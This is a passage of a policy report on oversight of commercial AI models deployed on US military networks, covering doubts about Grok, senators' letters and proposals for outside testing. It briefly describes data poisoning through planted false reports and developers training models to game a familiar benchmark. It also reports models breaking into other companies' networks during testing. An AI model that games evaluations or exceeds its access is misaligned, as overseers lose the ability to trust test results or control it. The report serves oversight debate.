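Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) described the result as "secret safety measures" and reported that lawmakers had attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalized the voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it in September.

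Semafor's *View* partly defends the secrecy. It concedes that nobody approves drugs or tests cars by secret methods, but argues that the framework's real use is to give the government early notice of what new models can do in cyberattack and defense. It adds that the government would want to keep this information private anyway, and that nobody expects the framework to certify a model as safe.

That is a good reason to hide the details of an attack that a model discovered, but a weaker one to hide which models the government reviews, who reviews them and what happens if one does badly. It also suggests that the framework does little for government editions, because a review of cyber risk wouldn't cover refusals or targeting. A model that is never released publicly, such as Claude Gov, might not trigger the review, though nobody can check this without the text.

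### Grok's route onto GenAI.mil

As far as is publicly known, officials have raised more doubts about Grok than about any other edition. Most of the evidence comes from unnamed sources in one Wall Street Journal article, *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (February 27, 2026).

According to these people, the National Security Agency reviewed several language models in November 2024 and found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with others, including Claude. The review is classified, so the concerns are not public. The concerns discouraged some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. During the Biden administration, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office also declined to pursue Grok. Officials there found it hard to trace xAI's training data and thought the guardrails were weak. They also thought xAI had done too little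 red teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its faults.

These judgments were about older models. Grok launched on GenAI.mil 21 months after the agency's review, and xAI released at least one major new version in between.

More recently, a team at the General Services Administration (GSA) reported that Grok's safety failures were not limited to unusual cases and "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". "Unguarded" probably means the model without the filters and instructions that surround it in a finished product. If so, a carefully built government edition could fix much of the problem. Whether it does depends on what xAI and the Pentagon added, which neither has described.

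A GSA official, Josh Gruenbaum, told the Journal that the agency had followed its procedures and would "keep it on schedule". "Schedule" probably refers to GSA's list of products that agencies may buy. But staff couldn't use Grok on USAi, GSA's own testing service, which displayed xAI's logo but offered only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

People who had reviewed Grok for the government also said it was more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model depends on. For example, a hostile state could publish thousands of false reports about a port, hoping they end up in the training data. The Pentagon's original plan to give Grok's military users live information from X would have made false posts a problem even without retraining.

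The Journal's article also has a point in Grok's favor. Officials found it good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games.

Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, left in mid-February. His team had circulated memos about Grok's safety problems, questioning whether it met government ethics standards, and had sent them up the chain of command. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that he left partly because safety and governance had become an afterthought. Johnson didn't confirm this, but referred the newspaper to a LinkedIn post in which he praised his staff and wrote that they had been "continually faced with impossible situations". His departure is evidence of a serious internal dispute, but it doesn't show whether his team was right about Grok.

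Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* describes how more than 30 organizations had already urged the White House budget office to bar Grok from federal use, in a third letter on the subject. The Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) published a letter asking Hegseth to say by March 2 what restrictions he had placed on AI in the department.

Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts who sits on the Armed Services Committee, asked the most detailed questions. She had first questioned xAI's Pentagon contract in September 2025 (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access*, 2026). On March 15, 2026, she sent Hegseth ten questions and requests about Grok (Warren, 2026). She asked for the agreement for classified systems and the department's communications with Musk and xAI. She also asked what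 would stop Grok from leaking secrets or contributing to "erroneous targeting decisions", and whether the Pentagon had put it through the testing and evaluation typical of other purchases.

Her letter makes the evidence look more current than it was. When she quoted the Journal on the National Security Agency's review, she left out the words "in November 2024", so a reader could think the agency had examined the version of Grok that was about to go onto classified networks. Her last question, about testing, doesn't depend on that review. It is the most useful of the ten, and the Pentagon could have answered it with a yes or no.

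Warren's deadline was March 30, and no formal reply has become public. The Mainstream's *Warren questions Pentagon over xAI Grok access to classified systems* quoted Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as looking forward to Grok's arrival, but he had told the Journal this more than two weeks before Warren wrote. The article also cited a senior official who said the Pentagon had brought Grok in for classified use but had not yet activated it.

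Grok for Government opened to GenAI.mil users on August 31. The Department of War gave low-stakes examples of its use: market research for purchasing staff and supply chain management. The department's announcement did not respond to the warnings. The IL5 accreditation the department cited is relevant to leaks but not to dangerous answers or poisoned data.

The Pentagon may have tested Grok thoroughly in the six months after the Journal's article and kept the results private. The delay is not evidence that it did, because ChatGPT Mil also opened late, on the same day, without any comparable warnings. The case does show that a department can accept a product despite written warnings from its own specialists, without having to explain the decision publicly.

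### Who could catch a misuse?

Suppose a unit is using a commercial model on a classified network to track people who attended a protest outside its base. The table shows what each overseer could learn and do about this, and what each is known to have done about government editions so far.

| Overseer | What they can see | What they can compel | Known action on these editions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders and military lawyers | The unit's operations and, if they ask, its logs | Commanders can stop the use; lawyers can only advise | None |
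| Pentagon testers | The model before installation | Tests, where department rules require them | Tests of new Claude models, by the California court's account |
| Inspectors general | Department records and staff | Documents, but not a change of policy | None |
| Congress | Whatever the Pentagon provides, including in secret | Documents and testimony, if a committee issues a subpoena; conditions on funding | Letters from individual senators |
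| Courts | Evidence the parties submit | Obedience to their orders | Rulings on Anthropic's designation, but on no military use of a model |
| Journalists | Released records and leaks | Release of records that no exemption covers, if a court agrees | More than 400 pages of contract papers |

### Commanders, lawyers and testers

The commander can end the tracking with one order, faster than anyone else, but may also be the person who asked for it. A military lawyer advises on whether an operation is lawful and could object to the tracking, but only after learning about it. The model's role can be easy to miss because a list of names looks the same whether an analyst or a model compiled it. A lawyer who doesn't know that a model was involved won't ask what data it searched.

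President Trump's June memorandum on military AI bans the use of advanced AI to "conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" on US citizens, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. However, unlawful surveillance was already prohibited, so the ban adds little to a lawyer's case.

Testers have stronger rules for weapons. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate" human judgment and rigorous testing, and it requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. For a gun that shoots down drones, testers could simulate thousands of attacks and count how often the software targets a friendly aircraft. They could then keep the weapon out of use until that number was acceptable.

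The directive covers only weapon systems, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that fills out travel forms. It probably doesn't apply to a model inside Maven that suggests "points of interest" either, as long as people choose the targets and a separate weapon hits them. The most dangerous reported use of these editions could therefore fall outside the Pentagon's main testing rule for autonomy. Other department rules on testing software may apply, but they weren't written to address whether a person is really deciding.

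It is also unclear what testers should count as "appropriate" judgment. Warren later asked Hegseth how the department decides this and whether he planned to change the directive.

### Inspectors general

An inspector general investigates waste, abuse and lawbreaking inside an agency. The Pentagon's inspector general has a legal right to the department's records and can interview staff and subpoena documents from contractors. In the protest example, an inspector with the right clearances could read the model's logs, compare them with the unit's orders and find out who approved the tracking. No other overseer in the table combines that access with distance from the chain of command.

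Inspectors can recommend changes but can't order the department to make them. The defense secretary can block an investigation that involves sensitive operational plans or intelligence, but has to tell Congress.

An inspector general could also have settled some questions about Grok, such as who read Johnson's memos and what testing followed. Warren's March letter relied on press reports, so presumably no inspector general had published findings by then. An inspector general also needs a reason to investigate, and the best source may be a company engineer with a security clearance who finds suspicious requests in the logs.

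### Congress

Individual members of Congress can ask questions but can't force anyone to answer them. A committee can issue subpoenas, but it normally needs the majority party's support. Warren, Ossoff and the other senators who have written about these editions are Democrats, and Republicans controlled the Senate in 2026.

Warren wrote again on July 6 about the eight companies in the May agreements for classified networks. Warren (2026) complained that despite earlier requests, including a letter of March 23, the Pentagon had disclosed nothing about the contracts beyond their "lawful operational use" standard. She also pointed out that when the department announced the deals, the only evidence of success it gave was how many people used AI and how much they used it.

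She asked for the full text of all eight contracts by July 20, including changes proposed during negotiations. Some of her questions would settle matters that outsiders can now only guess at:

- Do all eight companies have the same terms, and did any get narrower language than the Pentagon offered Anthropic?
- Is OpenAI's contract still the one it described in February?
- Does the department use AI at any stage of target selection, and how does it check targeting information that a model generates?
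- Does it use AI to analyze bulk data on Americans, including data it buys?
- What tests does it run to compare different companies' models for the same task?

She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not publicly released a model, and whether any official had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr.

Warren's letter mistakenly described purchased data on Americans as "incidental collection", a term that normally refers to intercepted messages. The Pentagon could exploit this by leaving purchases out of its answer about "incidental" surveillance, although another of her questions explicitly covers them. Warren asked for unclassified answers where practicable, whereas Senator Warner had offered companies a courier for classified answers. His approach would make companies more likely to answer, but the public would see less of what they said.

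Legislation would be stronger than any letter. Congress usually legislates on such matters through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy bill it passes nearly every year. In late April 2026, Axios reported that Congress was "far from passing" limits on military AI. Committees in both chambers planned to work on the bill that summer, and advocacy groups hoped to get safeguards into it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said more congressional offices had been contacting his group in recent weeks, but he thought Congress still wasn't giving the subject the attention it deserved.

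### Courts and freedom of information

A court can order the Pentagon to stop doing something, but only after a suitable plaintiff sues. Anthropic could sue because the government had publicly punished it. The protesters in the example would probably never learn that a model had tracked them, and without evidence of the tracking they would struggle to show a judge that it had harmed them. If they did find evidence, the government could argue that it was a state secret.

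The public has still learned more about how a government edition works from the Anthropic lawsuits than from any developer's announcement, because both sides had to submit sworn statements. These disclosures were incidental, since neither court was deciding whether a particular use of Claude was lawful.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. It doesn't apply to companies, and the agency can withhold classified material and confidential business information. The Intercept and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had to sue for the contract papers, which the government redacted on both grounds. Requests are slow and produce only what officials wrote down, so they would be very unlikely to reveal the protest tracking while it was happening.

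The lawsuit has nevertheless produced results that Warren's letters have not. Disclosure of the request for "minimal refusal rates" led both OpenAI and the Pentagon to state on the record that no such clause is in force. The released papers also show that the xAI and Google documents have no counterpart to OpenAI's redacted section on oversight. Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology told The Intercept that the public "deserves insight into how and under what constraints" the department uses the technology. The lawsuit has revealed a little about those constraints but almost nothing about how the department uses the technology.

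### Proposals for outside checks

Most proposals are for either better testing of the systems or more public information about them. The usual objection is the need for secrecy, but some of the proposals have bigger problems.

**Cleared outside evaluators.** Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute wants independent assessments to replace the companies' own risk forecasts. She told The Intercept that those forecasts have so far included little evidence and focused on speculative dangers that suit the companies. She also questioned whether firms whose models had broken into other companies' networks during testing should be designing guardrails.

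For a government edition, evaluators with security clearances could test the system as the military runs it, including its classifiers and tools, and publish a short unclassified summary. Secrecy is a manageable obstacle, since CAISI's agreements already support classified testing. Keeping the evaluators independent would be harder, because the Pentagon would control their access and perhaps their clearances, which gives evaluators who want to be invited back a reason to be lenient. Congress could reduce this problem by funding the evaluators separately and requiring the Pentagon to admit them.

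Americans for Responsible Innovation, a technology advocacy group, wants Congress to verify AI systems thoroughly before the Pentagon awards a contract, according to Axios. Chaudhry also wants better testing before deployment. Hegseth has told his department to treat slowness as the greater danger, so he would presumably object to the delay. Changes to the product are a more practical problem. The Pentagon awarded xAI its contract in July 2025 and launched Grok on GenAI.mil 13 months later, by which time a pre-award test would have been out of date.

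Continuous benchmarking, an idea from the Federation of American Scientists, handles this better. Testers would keep a standard set of tasks and run every new version through it, which might take days once the set exists. Developers could train their models to do well on a familiar set without making them safer, so testers would have to keep part of it secret and change that part regularly.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants a law that guarantees meaningful human control of AI weapons by giving the operator at least a few seconds to think. Without that time, it argues, the operator "can collapse into a rubber-stamping function". Critics could fairly object that this is too slow for a gun defending a ship against a missile, when there may be only five seconds to respond.

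The rule would barely delay planned strikes. One officer spending five seconds on each of the 1,000 targets that Central Command hit on the first day in Iran would need 83 minutes. But the rule would also protect very little, because nobody can check in five seconds whether a building marked as a barracks is now a school.

**Usage reports to Congress.** A law could require the Pentagon to report how it uses each edition. A useful report would give the number of requests that classifiers flagged, what reviewers did about them, and each time the government asked a supplier to loosen a safety setting. Even totals can be sensitive on a classified network, but the department could put the details in a classified annex for the congressional committees that already receive secret material. The more serious weakness is that the Pentagon would be reporting on itself. It might count millions of prompts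 and leave out mistakes, as in the figures Warren complained about in July. The reports would be more credible if an inspector general checked a sample of the logs each year.

Warren asked for the full contracts, and Chaudhry wants more transparency about the companies' dealings with the Pentagon. Secrecy is a fair objection to publishing contract terms that reveal prices, technical designs or the names of units.

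OpenAI published several of its contract clauses on permitted use in February and March, and there is no sign that this harmed an operation. If the Pentagon published the same clauses for all the suppliers, a reader could see whether Google's contract really contains "should not" where OpenAI's has "shall not", and could tell when a later amendment removed a limit. Publication would not show whether anyone obeyed the terms, but it is the easiest of these proposals and would take the department very little time, since the contracts already exist.
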